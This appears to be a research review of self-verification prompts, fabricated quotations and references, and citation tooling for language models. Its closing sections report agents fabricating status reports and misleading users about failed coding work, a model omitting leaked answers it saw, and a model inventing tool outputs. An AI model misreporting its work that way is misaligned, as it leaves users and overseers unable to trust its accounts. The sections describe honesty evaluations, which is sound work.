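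No published experiment found so far makes the plain request as long and emphatic as the self-checking instruction, though one may exist. The closest is *DoubtBench* (Ahuja, Dwivedi and Kurmi, 2026), which presents each of 6,400 puzzles under five conditions: no addition, words of self-doubt, an instruction to verify the answer, both together, and an instruction to verify without showing any intermediate reasoning. Adding self-doubt to the instruction to verify changed accuracy by between −1.43 and +2.59 percentage points, depending on the model. The conditions separate the effect of checking from that of self-doubt, but not from that of emphasis, because none of them simply asks the model, at the same length, to be accurate.

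*Instruction Duplication as an Inference-Time Control Primitive* (2026) tested one form of emphasis, giving an instruction twice. The share of responses with every requested element rose from 90.2% to 93.2%, and the text before the answer became about 7% longer. The number of correct answers stayed at 3,793 out of 6,300. Models can evidently show more of the requested work without getting more answers right.

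An instruction to verify can also make models more sensitive to assertive wording. In *AfriSyCo* (2026), "verify independently" made models less likely on average to choose a target answer that the conversation promoted. But the added effect of promoting that answer assertively rather than mildly almost doubled, from 20.5 to 40.2 percentage points. An experimenter who tests the instruction only with mild wording would overestimate its value.

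Writing questions and answers may also help when there is no draft to check. In *SQuARE*, Fleischer, Berchansky and colleagues (2025) gave models a question and some retrieved Wikipedia passages, and asked them to write and answer three related questions before answering the original. Llama 3.1 8B did better with this method than with ordinary step-by-step reasoning on all three tests. On a set of ambiguous questions, for example, it scored 28.8% rather than 24.8%. GPT-4o gained four points on one test and nothing on the other two.

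Each test had just 200 questions, so the smaller differences mean little. Still, the prompt, which resembles Chain-of-Verification without the verification, produced some of the same kind of benefit. The model had a source and gave better answers, though it had no draft to compare with the source. Asking for ten questions instead of three made no consistent difference. Adding a vote or a summary before the final answer usually lowered scores, and on one test the vote lowered the score from 92.5% to 81.0%.

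### How well a model judges its own answer

In *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?*, Phalod (2026) measured how well five small open models can tell their right answers from their wrong ones on multiple-choice questions. Each model first picked an answer. A second prompt showed it the question and its answer and asked whether the answer was correct. Phalod recorded the probability of "True" as the next token.

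Phalod compared this self-check with two scores that need no second prompt. Both use the probability that the model gave to the words of the chosen option. One averages over the tokens, and the other adds up their log-probabilities without adjusting for length. The measure of success is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than a coin toss:

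| Model and test | Average score | Summed score | Self-check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 7B, science questions | 0.555 | 0.753 | 0.886 |
| Qwen 7B, common misconceptions | 0.593 | 0.742 | 0.667 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill 8B, science questions | 0.511 | 0.533 | 0.463 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill 8B, common misconceptions | 0.614 | 0.578 | 0.494 |
| TinyLlama 1.1B, common misconceptions | 0.562 | 0.503 | 0.363 |

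The self-check did impressively well in the first row. Qwen 7B got 60.2% of the science questions right. If software withheld the 20% of its answers that the self-check rated lowest, 27.1% of the remaining answers would be wrong. Out of every 100 answers, it would withhold about 18 wrong ones and 2 right ones. It would therefore flag nearly half of the wrong answers and about 3% of the right ones, which makes it a real example of the kind of check in the earlier arithmetic.

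The other rows give reasons not to generalize from this result. On common misconceptions, Qwen's self-check did worse than the summed score, which requires no extra computation. TinyLlama tended to give higher confidence to its wrong answers than to its correct ones. DeepSeek's model is about the same size as Qwen 7B and comes from a family known for reasoning, yet its self-check was no better than chance. The wording of the check also affected a smaller Qwen model's score on the misconceptions test, which was 0.620 with one prompt and 0.548 with another.

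Even in the first row, the summed score is competitive with the self-check. When software withheld a fifth of the answers, the summed score left only 23.5% wrong, partly because it sometimes picks a different answer before any are withheld. When software withheld half, the self-check did better, leaving 12.1% wrong compared with 14.8% for the summed score.

In Phalod's experiment, the model gives a verdict on a written candidate answer without writing any reasoning first, so any judging has to happen in one forward pass. The experiment doesn't show whether this involves anything like a comparison, and the model has no source document to compare the answer with. The study measures the quality of the verdict but doesn't show that answers improve, since the verdict doesn't change an answer unless software uses it to withhold one.

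These models are small by current standards, so the results may not hold for larger ones. A model of any size might also rate its own output above better human work, and could then pass a draft it should reject.

Such a preference would probably matter less for quotations. When a model chooses between three of its own drafts, there is no human-written draft for it to undervalue, and "vehicles" is in the passage whichever word the model prefers. The preference could do more harm in a task like the press release, where the model has to decide whether a loosely worded claim has enough support.

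### Training a model to check

Huang and colleagues tested models that had no special training in checking. Developers have since used reinforcement learning much more, in which a program scores a model's outputs and training makes high-scoring outputs more likely. Models trained this way often start to check their work in their reasoning text without being told to, although later analyses suggest that many of these checks have little effect on the answer.

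Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, asked whether getting better at solving problems also makes a model better at judging solutions. They trained three small Qwen models on maths problems, with the usual reward for each right answer. The 1.5-billion-parameter model improved at solving problems but not at verifying its own solutions. When it judged another model's solutions, its accuracy rose only from 45.6% to 46.0%. The 3-billion model's accuracy as a judge fell from 59.8% to 55.2%.

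The researchers then tried the reverse, rewarding the model only for judging answers and not for solving problems. The model attempted each problem several times, and a program marked the attempts against the known answers. The researchers discarded malformed attempts and any problem that the model had failed every time. They balanced the remaining examples so that half were right and half wrong, since otherwise the model could earn rewards by always giving the more common verdict. The model then saw a problem with one of its own answers and earned a reward if it judged the answer correctly.

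Judging improved, to 62.3% for the smallest model. More surprisingly, the models trained only as judges could also solve problems about as well as those trained to solve them:

| Model size (parameters) | Trained to solve: accuracy | Trained to judge: accuracy | Trained to solve: tokens per answer | Trained to judge: tokens per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 20.2% | 21.7% | 1,604 | 1,227 |
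| 3 billion | 28.5% | 29.5% | 3,273 | 1,936 |
| 7 billion | 38.9% | 38.4% | 4,458 | 1,152 |

These are averages over six sets of maths problems, and training as a judge did worse than training as a solver on some of them. On one recent competition, the largest model scored 11.7% after training as a judge and 18.1% after training as a solver. Alternating between the two kinds of training gave the best average at every model size except 3 billion parameters, where it came within 0.1 points of training only as a judge.

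Chen and colleagues also tested whether models trained as judges catch mistakes in the middle of a solution. They had GPT-4.1 insert errors into the opening steps of 1,545 solutions and asked each model to continue from there. The model trained as a judge recovered significantly more often than either the original model or the one trained to solve problems. Because the researchers planted the errors, this is better evidence of real checking than a high score would be. However, the model had only the problem to check against, so the study shows that answers improved but doesn't test whether the model can check them against a separate source.

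Chen and colleagues tested a model before and after it was trained as a judge. They had it vote on sampled answers, as in self-consistency, and then also took into account its own verdicts on those answers. On four sets of problems, the verdicts changed accuracy by 0.0, +0.2, −0.1 and −3.6 points before the training, and by +3.4, +1.2, +1.4 and 0.0 points after it. The +3.4 came from a competition with 30 problems, so it amounts to one more right answer. The results from before the training may be the most useful for someone writing a prompt, because an instruction to check can only draw on the checking ability a model already has, and the untrained model's verdicts added very little to the vote.

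A different kind of training can change when a model checks its answers. In *Verbalized Confidence Triggers Self-Verification* (2025), models trained to state their confidence wrote longer responses when their confidence was low, nearly five times the usual length at the lowest level. Almost all of the answers they corrected involved an explicit check. Low confidence may not have caused the longer responses, since hard questions could produce both, but the results suggest that a model can check its answers without a fixed instruction in every prompt.

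### Several drafts in one response

The composite prompt asks for three drafts in one response, whereas self-consistency collects its candidates from separate runs. *Asking a Language Model for Diverse Responses* (Troshin, Fokkens and colleagues, 2025) compared the two approaches on GSM8K with five Qwen3 models. The wording was far more varied when a model listed its solutions in one response than when it wrote five separately. For the 14-billion-parameter model, the share of distinct word sequences was 70% in the list and 38% in the separate solutions. The lists had only two to four usable solutions, which probably exaggerates the difference, because a shorter list has less room for repetition.

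The solutions in a list varied more in wording than the separate samples did, but in all five models they gave no more distinct final answers and were less likely to include a right one. The average accuracy of the solutions usually fell by a point or two, but for a 4-billion-parameter model built for reasoning, it fell from 89% to 73%. Part of the loss may come from solutions that the software couldn't read. The lists also had fewer chances to include a right answer. These models write their reasoning text once and then list all the solutions, so a mistake in that text can affect all of them.

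Training can change this. In *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026), a model trained to give three answers per response produced nearly twice as many unique answers as one trained to give a single answer, when each gave 30 in total. The single-answer model's separate runs repeated much of the same reasoning, even when they ended in different answers. The tasks also differed from GSM8K, where each problem has one right answer. They included medical diagnosis, where several answers may be plausible.

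Quotation is more like GSM8K in this respect, and variety could do harm. The passage about the pier contains only one sentence in Pell's words, so a model that has to write three different drafts can quote it once and must then shorten it, alter it or invent something. None of these experiments had the model choose from its list afterwards or compare its drafts with a source. They therefore don't show whether a check would undo the harm or improve the final answers.

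### Checking with the source in view

Few of these experiments gave the model a document. Candussio (2026), in *A Dialectic Pipeline for Improving LLM Robustness*, included the relevant Wikipedia passages in every prompt. The model answers a question, comments on whether the answer is correct and why, and then makes a final decision. The questions, such as which of two magazines started first, require facts from more than one passage. Candussio reports significantly better results than with the models' standard answers, and consistently better results than with step-by-step reasoning alone.

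This study is the closest of these to a self-checking prompt with a supplied source, and it reports better answers. But a model that reads the passages three times has three chances to find the right fact, whether or not it compares anything with its first answer. To show that the verdict depends on the source, an experimenter would have to keep the first answer fixed and swap the two magazines' founding dates in the passages.

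*Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) tested AI agents on medical images accompanied by falsified findings. An instruction to verify automated findings against the image lowered the study's error measure from 83.3% to 50.0% for Claude Haiku 4.5, and two other models also improved. The samples were small, and none of the improvements remained statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The agents may have compared the findings with the image, or the instruction may only have made them less likely to accept automated findings.

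Their explanations do little to help decide between the two. Every explanation given with the instruction cited the image, but none mentioned that the image and the findings disagreed, with or without the instruction.

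## Experiments on fabricated quotations and references

A model can compare a quotation with its source only if the source is in its context. Users often ask for a politician's remark or a few papers on a topic without supplying any documents, so the model has to rely on what it retained from training. A self-checking prompt can then only make it draw on the same memory again. Error rates with and without the source differ so much that a single figure for "fabricated quotations" would be of little use.

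### References from memory

References to books and papers are a convenient test because a web search can usually show whether a title exists. In *Do Language Models Know When They're Hallucinating References?*, Agrawal, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) asked six models for five existing references on each of 200 computer science topics. They counted a title as invented if a web search for the exact phrase found nothing. Four experts labelled 100 of GPT-4's titles by hand, and each agreed with the search on at least 99 of them. Judged by the search, GPT-4 invented 46.8% of its titles, ChatGPT 59.6% and Llama 2 13B 76.7%.

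The researchers then tested whether each model could recognize references it had invented without looking anything up. For the direct question, they asked whether the paper exists in three different wordings, sampled ten answers to each, and used the share of "yes" answers as a score. For the indirect question, they asked who wrote the paper in three separate sessions, had the model estimate how much the lists of authors overlapped, from 0 to 100%, and averaged the estimates. They adapted this method from police interviews, in which detectives question witnesses separately and ask open questions because invented details are less likely to agree. For a supposed survey of communication complexity, two sessions produced lists with no author in common.

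With GPT-4, a randomly chosen real title scored higher than a randomly chosen invented one 87.8% of the time on the indirect question and 88.7% of the time on the best direct question. The indirect question worked better than the direct ones for ChatGPT and Llama 2 70B. Combining both types worked best for every model, but was still ineffective for GPT-3 and the two smaller Llama models.

GPT-4 therefore had some information about which titles were real, even though it had just generated the fake ones as "existing references". This is encouraging for self-checking prompts, but the experiment had two advantages over them. It ran each question in its own session, as the better versions of Chain-of-Verification do, and used software to combine the answers. In a single prompt, the model could repeat its first list of authors.

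Separate sessions can also give the same wrong answer. GPT-4 invented a book called *Introduction to Operations Research and Decision Making*, and in all three sessions it credited the book to the writers of a real one, *Introduction to Operations Research*. A slightly wrong version of a famous quotation could pass a consistency check in the same way. Agrawal and colleagues point out that looking titles up in a publication index would be more accurate than any of their questions.

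Newer models still invent references. *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models* (2026) reports fabrication rates from 10.2% to 98.4% for models without web search. Among the five models released in 2026, 35.3% of responses contained an invented reference, and only 31.8% were right in every detail. Claude Opus 4.8 had the lowest rate of all, partly because it answered only about half the time. Around a fifth of the references it did give were probably invented.

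The rates also depend on the task and how researchers count fabrications. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) cites an early study in which GPT-4 invented 18% of the references in short literature reviews, far below the 46.8% that Agrawal and colleagues found. In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026), the rate for legal questions under a neutral prompt was 17.87%, partly because the main analysis did not count unverifiable citations as fabricated.

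### Asking and training for verbatim text

An instruction much simpler than a self-check can make a model's wording follow a known source more closely. In *According to*, Weller, Marone and colleagues (2023) added phrases such as "Answer according to Wikipedia" to questions, without supplying any Wikipedia text. They then measured what share of the overlapping 25-character strings in each response appeared anywhere in a copy of Wikipedia. Wikipedia pages themselves scored 99.9%, and random documents from a large training set scored about 17%.

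On questions people had typed into Google, ChatGPT's score rose from 32.8% to 37.0% when the prompt told it to use only information attributable to Wikipedia. Across models and tests, the relative gains ranged from 5% to 105%. Telling ChatGPT to use information from Reddit lowered the score to 26.5%, so the effect came from the content of the instruction and not just from adding a sentence. A prompt ending in "Here's a direct quote:" raised the score by only one point and cut the share of correct answers from 32.9% to 27.6%.

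None of these prompts includes an instruction to draft or check answers. The results support the explanation that an instruction can improve copying by changing next-word probabilities, though the gain for ChatGPT was small.

Training had a much larger effect. Zhang, Marone and colleagues (2024), in *Verifiable by Design*, introduced Quote-Tuning, which starts by sampling several answers to each question. Software scores the answers for overlap with Wikipedia and pairs a higher-scoring answer with a lower-scoring one of similar length. Training then makes the model more likely to produce answers like the first. The researchers also tried using the score at answer time, by having the model write 32 answers and letting software pick the one with the most overlap:

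| Llama 2 7B Chat | Overlap with Wikipedia, Google questions | Overlap with Wikipedia, Reddit questions |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 34.9% | 26.8% |
| "According to" prompt | 36.2% | 28.0% |
| Software picks the best of 32 answers | 50.4% | 37.6% |
| Quote-Tuning | 54.5% | 41.4% |

The largest relative gain in any of their experiments was 130%. The third row of the table is the closest to a self-checking prompt because it involves real drafts and a real comparison with a source, although software does the comparing. Quote-Tuning did even better with a single answer and no check while answering, because the comparison had already happened during training. More verbatim text is therefore poor evidence that a model drafted or verified anything while answering.

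The overlap score is also a poor test of any particular quotation, because it ignores quotation marks and an invented six-word remark would hardly lower the score of a page otherwise copied from Wikipedia. More overlap doesn't guarantee a correct answer either. When Weller and colleagues asked one model for the slogan of Smokey Bear, a mascot for preventing forest fires, the "according to" prompt produced an explanation with more Wikipedia text but the wrong slogan, "Only you can remember".

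### GopherCite: exact words and sufficient evidence

When a model quotes from a supplied source, software can prevent it from misquoting. *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (Menick, Trebacz and colleagues, 2022) describes GopherCite, a 280-billion-parameter model trained to answer questions from web pages or from a document the user provides. GopherCite writes its answers in a fixed format, with the claim in angle brackets, then the document's title in round brackets, then a quotation in square brackets. Once the model opens the square bracket, software can restrict it to tokens that continue an exact passage of the document. If GopherCite were quoting Pell and had reached "this summer, but no", the only permitted continuation would be "vehicles", even if the model gave "lorries" a higher probability.

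Without that restriction, the model produced perfect quotations about 75% of the time after a short period of training. The restriction raises this to 100% because it prevents the model from producing a wrong quotation, so the model doesn't need to draft or check.

Software could not judge whether a quotation was good evidence, so human raters decided whether each answer was "plausible", meaning a reasonable reply to the question, and "supported", meaning that the quotation was enough to convince them that the whole answer was true. GopherCite's answers met both conditions 80% of the time on a selection of Google questions and 67% of the time on a selection of Reddit questions. These figures rose to 90% and 80% when GopherCite declined to answer the third of questions for which a separate model scored its answers lowest.

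GopherCite writes its claim before the quotation, so it generates evidence for something it has already written. Menick and colleagues did not try to ensure that the quotation reflects why the model made the claim. They also found that the model could pick misleading evidence from reputable sources.

### How accurately current models quote

The most detailed recent measurements come from medicine. In *Verifiable by Construction*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave fourteen models the relevant sections of four clinical guidelines and asked them 222 questions. The prompt required a short verbatim quotation for every clinical claim. Software compared the quotations with the guidelines, first character by character and then under looser rules for formatting and ellipses. Another model judged whether the matching quotations supported the whole claim. Two of the researchers labelled 70 examples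 by hand and agreed with that model about 90% of the time.

| Model | Quotations that match exactly | Quotations that match under either rule | Claims with a matching quotation that it fully supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 55.8% | 66.2% | 36.2% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 44.8% | 69.0% | 44.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 94.3% | 97.4% | 76.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 100% | 100% | 73.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 99.5% | 100% | 37.8% |

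Eleven of the fourteen models had match rates above 94%, so for most current models a prompt that only asks for word-for-word comparison could catch few errors on this task. However, the questions made accurate quotation easier, because the researchers had GPT-4o mini generate them from sections of the guidelines so that the guidelines would contain the answers. Models are probably more likely to invent a passage when the source has no suitable one.

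All the models except GPT-4.1 mini could write reasoning text before answering. Some may have checked their quotations there, but the study did not examine this. Claude Haiku 4.5 could use up to 16,384 reasoning tokens and still misquoted the guidelines in nearly a third of its citations, so room for a written check is evidently not enough to prevent misquotation.

Claude Opus 5 quoted almost perfectly, but most of its claims went further than the quotations beside them. In one answer it recommended low-dose aspirin "started from 12 weeks' gestation" and quoted a sentence about aspirin that didn't mention when to start. Longer claims had this problem more often, though length did not explain the whole difference between models. For 316 of 345 Opus 5 claims that went beyond their quotations, a second model found another passage in the supplied sections that supported the rest of the claim,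 and software confirmed that it had quoted the passage exactly.

### Changing the instruction

The same study changed one line of the prompt to ask for a passage "that supports EVERY point the claim makes" instead of "a SHORT verbatim passage". Among claims with a matching quotation, the share with full support rose for every model, by 11.3 percentage points on average, while the accuracy of the wording hardly changed. The quotations also became about 27% longer. As in Huang and colleagues' writing task, stating the requirement clearly helped without any self-correction. Overall, GPT-4.1 mini was an exception because it attached quotations to fewer of its claims under the new prompt, so the share of all its claims with full support fell from 13.2% to 8.3%.

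Quotations may be much less accurate when the prompt doesn't require exact wording. In *Automated IEP Generation from Traditional Chinese Parent-Teacher Interviews via Corpus-Grounded Feature Diffusion* (2026), models had to extract parents' concerns from interview transcripts, with a quotation for each. The prompt asked for concerns drawn from the parent's own words but didn't say that the quotations had to be verbatim. Only 46.9% of GPT-5.4's quotations matched the transcripts, or 59.4% if punctuation was ignored. DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 95.0% with the same prompt. The test had only ten transcripts, and its language and task differ from the clinical study's, so the prompt may not be the main reason for GPT-5.4's much lower score.

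Neither study added an instruction to draft and check. *Enhancing Factual Accuracy and Citation Generation in LLMs via Multi-Stage Self-Verification* (2025) removed individual stages from a self-checking procedure and reports that each one helped. But its verification stage simulates the evidence instead of looking it up, so the result doesn't show that a model can check quotations against a document. None of these experiments gives the model a passage and changes only the drafting and checking steps.

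*News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study by the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC, covers consumer products that search the web and so also have sources to quote from. Journalists in 18 countries examined answers that ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity gave to news questions in May and June 2025. They found significant problems with the quotations in 12% of the 1,053 responses that contained direct quotations. The rate was 20% for Gemini and 4% for Copilot, which used the fewest quotations. These figures combine altered, invented and misattributed quotations, and they count responses, so they are not directly comparable with rates per quotation.

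### Checking a quotation by exact match

The clinical study's matching rules are specific enough to apply to the harbour passage. A program that followed them would work like this:

1. It extracts each quotation from the answer.
2. It searches the passage for exactly the same characters.
3. If it finds nothing, it puts both texts into a standard form and searches again. It ignores capital letters, treats curly and straight quotation marks as the same, and reduces repeated spaces to one.
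4. If the quotation contains an ellipsis, it looks for the pieces on either side, which must appear in the passage in the same order. It ignores pieces shorter than ten characters, but at least two longer ones must remain.
5. If all of these searches fail, it rejects the quotation.

The correct quotation from Pell fails at the first attempt. In the passage, her sentence ends with a comma before "Pell told the board", while the candidate ends with a full stop. The standard form doesn't remove that difference, so the program also has to ignore punctuation at the end of a quotation. With that addition, it gives these results for quotations attributed to Pell:

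| Quotation | Result | What is wrong with it |
|---|---|---|
| "The pier can carry foot traffic this summer, but no lorries until we replace the eastern piles." | Rejected | One word differs |
| "I would not let my own family walk on that pier." | Rejected | Invented |
| "The pier can carry foot traffic this summer, but no ... lorries ... until we replace the eastern piles." | Accepted | "Lorries" is too short for the program to check |
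| "The pier can carry ... vehicles until we replace the eastern piles." | Accepted | The ellipsis reverses the meaning |
| "The pier can carry foot traffic this summer." | Accepted | It leaves out the ban on vehicles |
| "Members voted five to two to pay for the repairs." | Accepted | Pell didn't say it |

Checking every piece, however short, would fix the problem in the third row. The fourth is harder to fix because both pieces are genuine and in the right order. A developer could ban ellipses, but this would also reject honest abridgements. For the last row, the program could search only the quoted words in the passage, but it would still need to work out who said them. One of the news assistants made this kind of mistake when it said President Zelensky had described a minerals deal as "balanced and fair". The article it cited correctly attributed the words to a Ukrainian minister.

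Some programs accept near matches, which is useful when a scanned document contains "eastem" for "eastern". A common measure counts the single-character changes needed to turn one text into the other. Changing "vehicles" to "lorries" takes six. Deleting "no" and the space after it takes only three, although it removes the ban on vehicles on the pier. A program that allowed up to five changes would reject the quotation with "lorries" and accept the one without "no".

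### Anthropic's Citations feature

Some products have software copy the quotation, so that the model never has to reproduce it. The programmer Willison credits Matt Yeung with describing this pattern under the name "Deterministic Quoting". Anthropic's *Citations*, a guide to a feature for developers, describes a version of it for Claude:

1. Software divides each supplied document into sentences, or uses divisions that the developer has chosen.
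2. Claude generates an answer containing citations in a standard format.
3. Software converts each citation into a location in the document and the text found there.

For plain text, the location is a range of character positions. In Anthropic's example, the document reads "The grass is green. The sky is blue." and the response attaches the first sentence and positions 0 to 20 to the claim that the grass is green. The cited text doesn't count as output tokens.

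The smallest unit a citation can return is normally a sentence, so a citation of Pell's remark would probably include "but no vehicles" and "Pell told the board", without the misleading ellipsis. However, the developer can choose smaller units, and even a complete sentence can mislead if the next one qualifies it.

A May 2026 version of Anthropic's *Citations* states that citations are "guaranteed to contain valid pointers" to the supplied documents. The cited location therefore exists, but the passage may not support the claim, and the document may be wrong. The guarantee doesn't cover Claude's own sentences, so Claude could write that Pell had banned lorries and attach her actual words about vehicles. Quotations from PDFs come from text that software has extracted from the file, and that text may contain errors.

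Claude can also leave a claim without a citation. When developers use the feature to extract data, Anthropic advises them to check that every field has a value and at least one citation, because the system guarantees neither. Anthropic reports that in its tests the feature produced more precise citations, and missed fewer, than prompts asking for citations did, but it gives no figures.

### Errors that need a model to catch them

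Software does the word-for-word comparison in the composite prompt more reliably than a model, which can overlook a mismatch. *Is this Citation on Point?* (2026) tested whether models could tell that a page cited in a legal text didn't support the text. Some of the texts included quotations supposedly from the cited page. In 92% of the hard cases with such quotations where GPT-5 wrongly accepted the citation, the quoted words weren't on the page, so a simple text search would have caught nearly all of these mistakes. The figure covers only GPT-5's mistakes, so it isn't the share of all missing quotations that GPT-5 overlooks.

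In about two-thirds of the cases in which models wrongly accepted a citation, they also wrote that the page "expressly states" or "directly supports" the point. A developer who relied on such a statement would have ended up with a bad citation despite the reported check.

When a model cites references from memory, looking them up in a publication index is also better than asking the model again. But the lookup shows only that a work exists, so someone still has to read it to find out whether it supports the claim.

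A self-checking prompt is more useful when the quoted words are genuine but misused. String matching can't detect that an ellipsis has reversed Pell's meaning, that the sentence about the vote is not hers, or that a quotation about aspirin lacks the date given in the claim. The clinical study shows that a model can often find the missing evidence when given a single claim and the source, though the study used a separate model with its own prompt. *VeriCite* (2025) also used a separate model to test whether cited passages supported the statements. Removing that step barely changed how many answers were correct, but it made the citations less reliable.

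A developer could therefore leave the matching to software and use the prompt for checks that a text search cannot do. For the harbour question, the developer could tell the model to check who said the words, whether the omitted part of the sentence changes their meaning, and whether they support everything in the answer. The model may still get these wrong, particularly if it repeats the reasoning behind its draft.

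## What developers and users report from deployed models

Anthropic and OpenAI see their models used for many more kinds of tasks than these experiments cover, and they base their prompting guides partly on that experience. They publish few of the results behind the guides, and their advice on self-checking depends heavily on the model.

### Advice for different models

Anthropic's *Prompting best practices*, the general guide for current Claude models, still includes a self-check for developers to add to their prompts: "Before you finish, verify your answer against [test criteria]." Anthropic reports that this "catches errors reliably, especially for coding and math", but makes an exception for Claude Opus 5. *Prompting Claude Opus 5* advises developers to delete such instructions, even short ones like "double-check your answer", because the model already verifies its work. Anthropic reports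 that deleting them saves tokens "with no loss in quality".

The wasted tokens suggest that the instruction makes Opus 5 write more checks, but that these mostly repeat what it would have done anyway. In an earlier experiment, giving models an instruction twice similarly made their responses longer without making more of them correct.

A model can also check its work carefully against the wrong standard. In the study of clinical guidelines, Opus 5 quoted accurately but often claimed more than its quotations supported. Anthropic's suggested self-check leaves a blank for the test criteria, and the criteria a developer chooses may matter more than the words "verify your answer".

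Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5* advises developers to ask explicitly for checks at regular intervals during long tasks. Anthropic recommends using subagents, separate runs of a model with their own contexts, for these checks and reports that verifiers with a fresh context "tend to outperform self-critique". It gives no figures, but the claim is consistent with the gains that Chain-of-Verification found from hiding the draft.

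To limit cost, one of Anthropic's sample prompts for Opus 5 includes the opposite instruction: "do not use subagents to verify or double-check your own work". Opus 5 and Fable 5 may also need different amounts of checking, since Anthropic promotes Fable 5 for work that takes a person days or weeks, where an early mistake can spoil everything that follows.

OpenAI puts more emphasis on tools. Its *Model guidance* for GPT-5.5 recommends giving the model a way to test its output, such as running a program's tests or rendering a page and inspecting the result. If the model can't run a check, it should explain why and describe the next best one.

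OpenAI also advises against detailed procedures for GPT-5.5 unless every step is necessary. One example of what to avoid begins "First inspect A, then inspect B, then compare every field". The composite prompt about the harbour board, with its three drafts and word-for-word comparison, is similar in style. A developer following OpenAI's advice would instead describe the result: an exact quotation from the passage, or "No matching quotation" if there isn't one. This is close to a plain request, which would make a good control for a self-checking prompt. OpenAI doesn't report whether the shorter version prevents as many fabricated quotations.

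OpenAI's *Using GPT-6.2* still contains a self-check, but it concerns unfinished work. Before ending its turn, the model should check that the work "fully satisfies what the user asked for" and carry out any remaining steps or verification. The block that Singh and Okcular wrote for GPT-5.2 targeted unsupported claims. A GPT-6.2 response could pass the completion check and still contain a misquotation, unless the user had asked for exact quotations and the model counted that as part of the task.

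### How much a prompt controls

Newer models can usually write out a check in their reasoning before they reply. OpenAI tells developers who ran earlier models with reasoning set to "none" to use "low" with GPT-6.2. At high effort and above, Claude Fable 5.2 writes reasoning text before almost every reply. In Anthropic's tests at medium effort and above, it still wrote reasoning text when told to answer directly without deliberating. The effort setting affected this more than the wording of the prompt did, and the same could be true when a prompt asks for more checking.

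Getting the model to show its checks can be harder. Opus 5 and Fable 5 may refuse a prompt that asks them to write out their internal reasoning in the answer. For Opus 5, Anthropic suggests asking for a short explanation or a summary of the actions taken, but this gives the developer only the model's own account of its checking. A safer option is to make separate requests for a draft, a review and a revision, which Anthropic suggests for developers who want to inspect the intermediate steps. The draft is then ordinary output that the developer can save.

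These products also make some independent tests difficult. Claude models since version 4.6 return an error when a request ends with a partly written answer, so an experimenter can't change a verdict from "Matches" to "Rejected" and let the model continue. With GPT-6.2, OpenAI's software discards hidden reasoning if someone edits an earlier part of the conversation, so an experimenter can't change the passage while keeping the reasoning fixed. The software also no longer returns token probabilities, which Phalod's test of self-checks relied on. Outsiders can still compare answers with and without an instruction, but they know less than the developers about what happens between the instruction and the answer.

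### Auditing claims against tool results

The most favourable account of a checking instruction comes from Anthropic's guide to Fable 5. It concerns agents, which do long tasks by calling tools such as a program that runs tests. Software adds each tool's output to the model's context as text. At the end, the agent writes a report on what it has done, which sometimes includes work that never happened.

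To keep models from misreporting their work, Anthropic suggests a prompt that begins, "Before reporting progress, audit each claim against a tool result from this session." Under this prompt, the model should report only work it can point to evidence for, and label anything it has not yet verified. It should also include the output of any failed tests and admit to any skipped steps. In Anthropic's testing, the prompt "nearly eliminated fabricated status reports", even on tasks designed to produce them.

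Suppose an agent repairs a program and runs its tests, and the tool returns "11 passed, 1 failed". The agent is about to report that the program works and that all the tests pass. If it follows the instruction, it checks the tool result, sees that not all the tests passed, and reports the failure. If it had not run the tests, it would have no result to point to and should describe the repair as untested.

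Anthropic's test is good evidence that an instruction can improve what a deployed model reports. The instruction had a large effect on difficult cases, whereas Huang and colleagues found that models got worse when they reviewed their own maths solutions. The audit is easier than reviewing maths, because the agent can read "1 failed" in its context instead of having to find the mistake itself.

It is less clear that the audit itself caused the improvement. The same block of text includes several plain requests for honesty, such as "Report outcomes faithfully". Anthropic does not describe testing those requests alone, so they may account for much of the effect.

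Anthropic also gives no rates, number of tasks or definition of a fabricated report. "Nearly eliminated" could describe a fall from 60% to 2% or from 5% to 0.2%, and a developer would value these very differently. Anthropic also doesn't mention how many true claims the model left out. That number matters because an agent could avoid ever fabricating a success by describing all its work as unverified, which would make its reports useless.

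A developer could settle much of this with two more tests. One would compare the full block with a version of the same length that asks only for honesty. The other would keep the agent's earlier work fixed and change the tool result from "11 passed, 1 failed" to "12 passed". If the agent's report changed to match, that would show that the report depends on the tool result, even if the agent only copied the number.

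### Honesty tests without the instruction

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which are the same underlying model with different safeguards, describes a related test. Researchers collected transcripts from earlier training runs in which a model had failed part of a coding task and then misled the user in its summary. They removed the summary, presented the rest to another model as that model's own work, and asked what it had done. Some versions of the question were neutral and others began with praise.

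Anthropic reports that earlier Claude models gave dishonest summaries more than half the time. Mythos 5 did so much less often, though slightly more often than Opus 4.8. So how often models report failures can vary greatly from one model to another, even without special instructions. A developer who adopted the audit instruction while upgrading to Fable 5 could easily credit the instruction with an improvement that came from the new model.

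Anthropic calls this and similar tests "toy" evaluations. The transcripts are shorter than those where the problem appears in real use, and they contain another model's work. But they come from cases that had already led one model to write a false summary, so they are probably harder than a random sample of the same length.

In another test from the system card, Anthropic had models solve problems on its internal systems, where they might come across leaked answers. When the prompt explicitly asked the model to report any leaked information it saw, Mythos 5 still failed to do so in about 25% of the episodes in which it had seen some. Claude models admitted it in the vast majority of cases when someone asked afterwards. Reporting a leak is not the same task as auditing a claim, but the result shows that a model can leave out relevant facts in its context even when told to report them.

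Models also invent tool results. In 500 prompts, Anthropic asked for something that needed a tool, such as running a program or reading a file, without providing one. Mythos 5 avoided inventing a result 87% of the time, compared with 95% for Opus 4.8. In the other 13%, Mythos 5 made up the output and gave the user the impression that it had run the tool. The model could catch this in an audit only if it could tell a real result from one it had written. Software can always tell them apart, because it has a record of every tool it ran.

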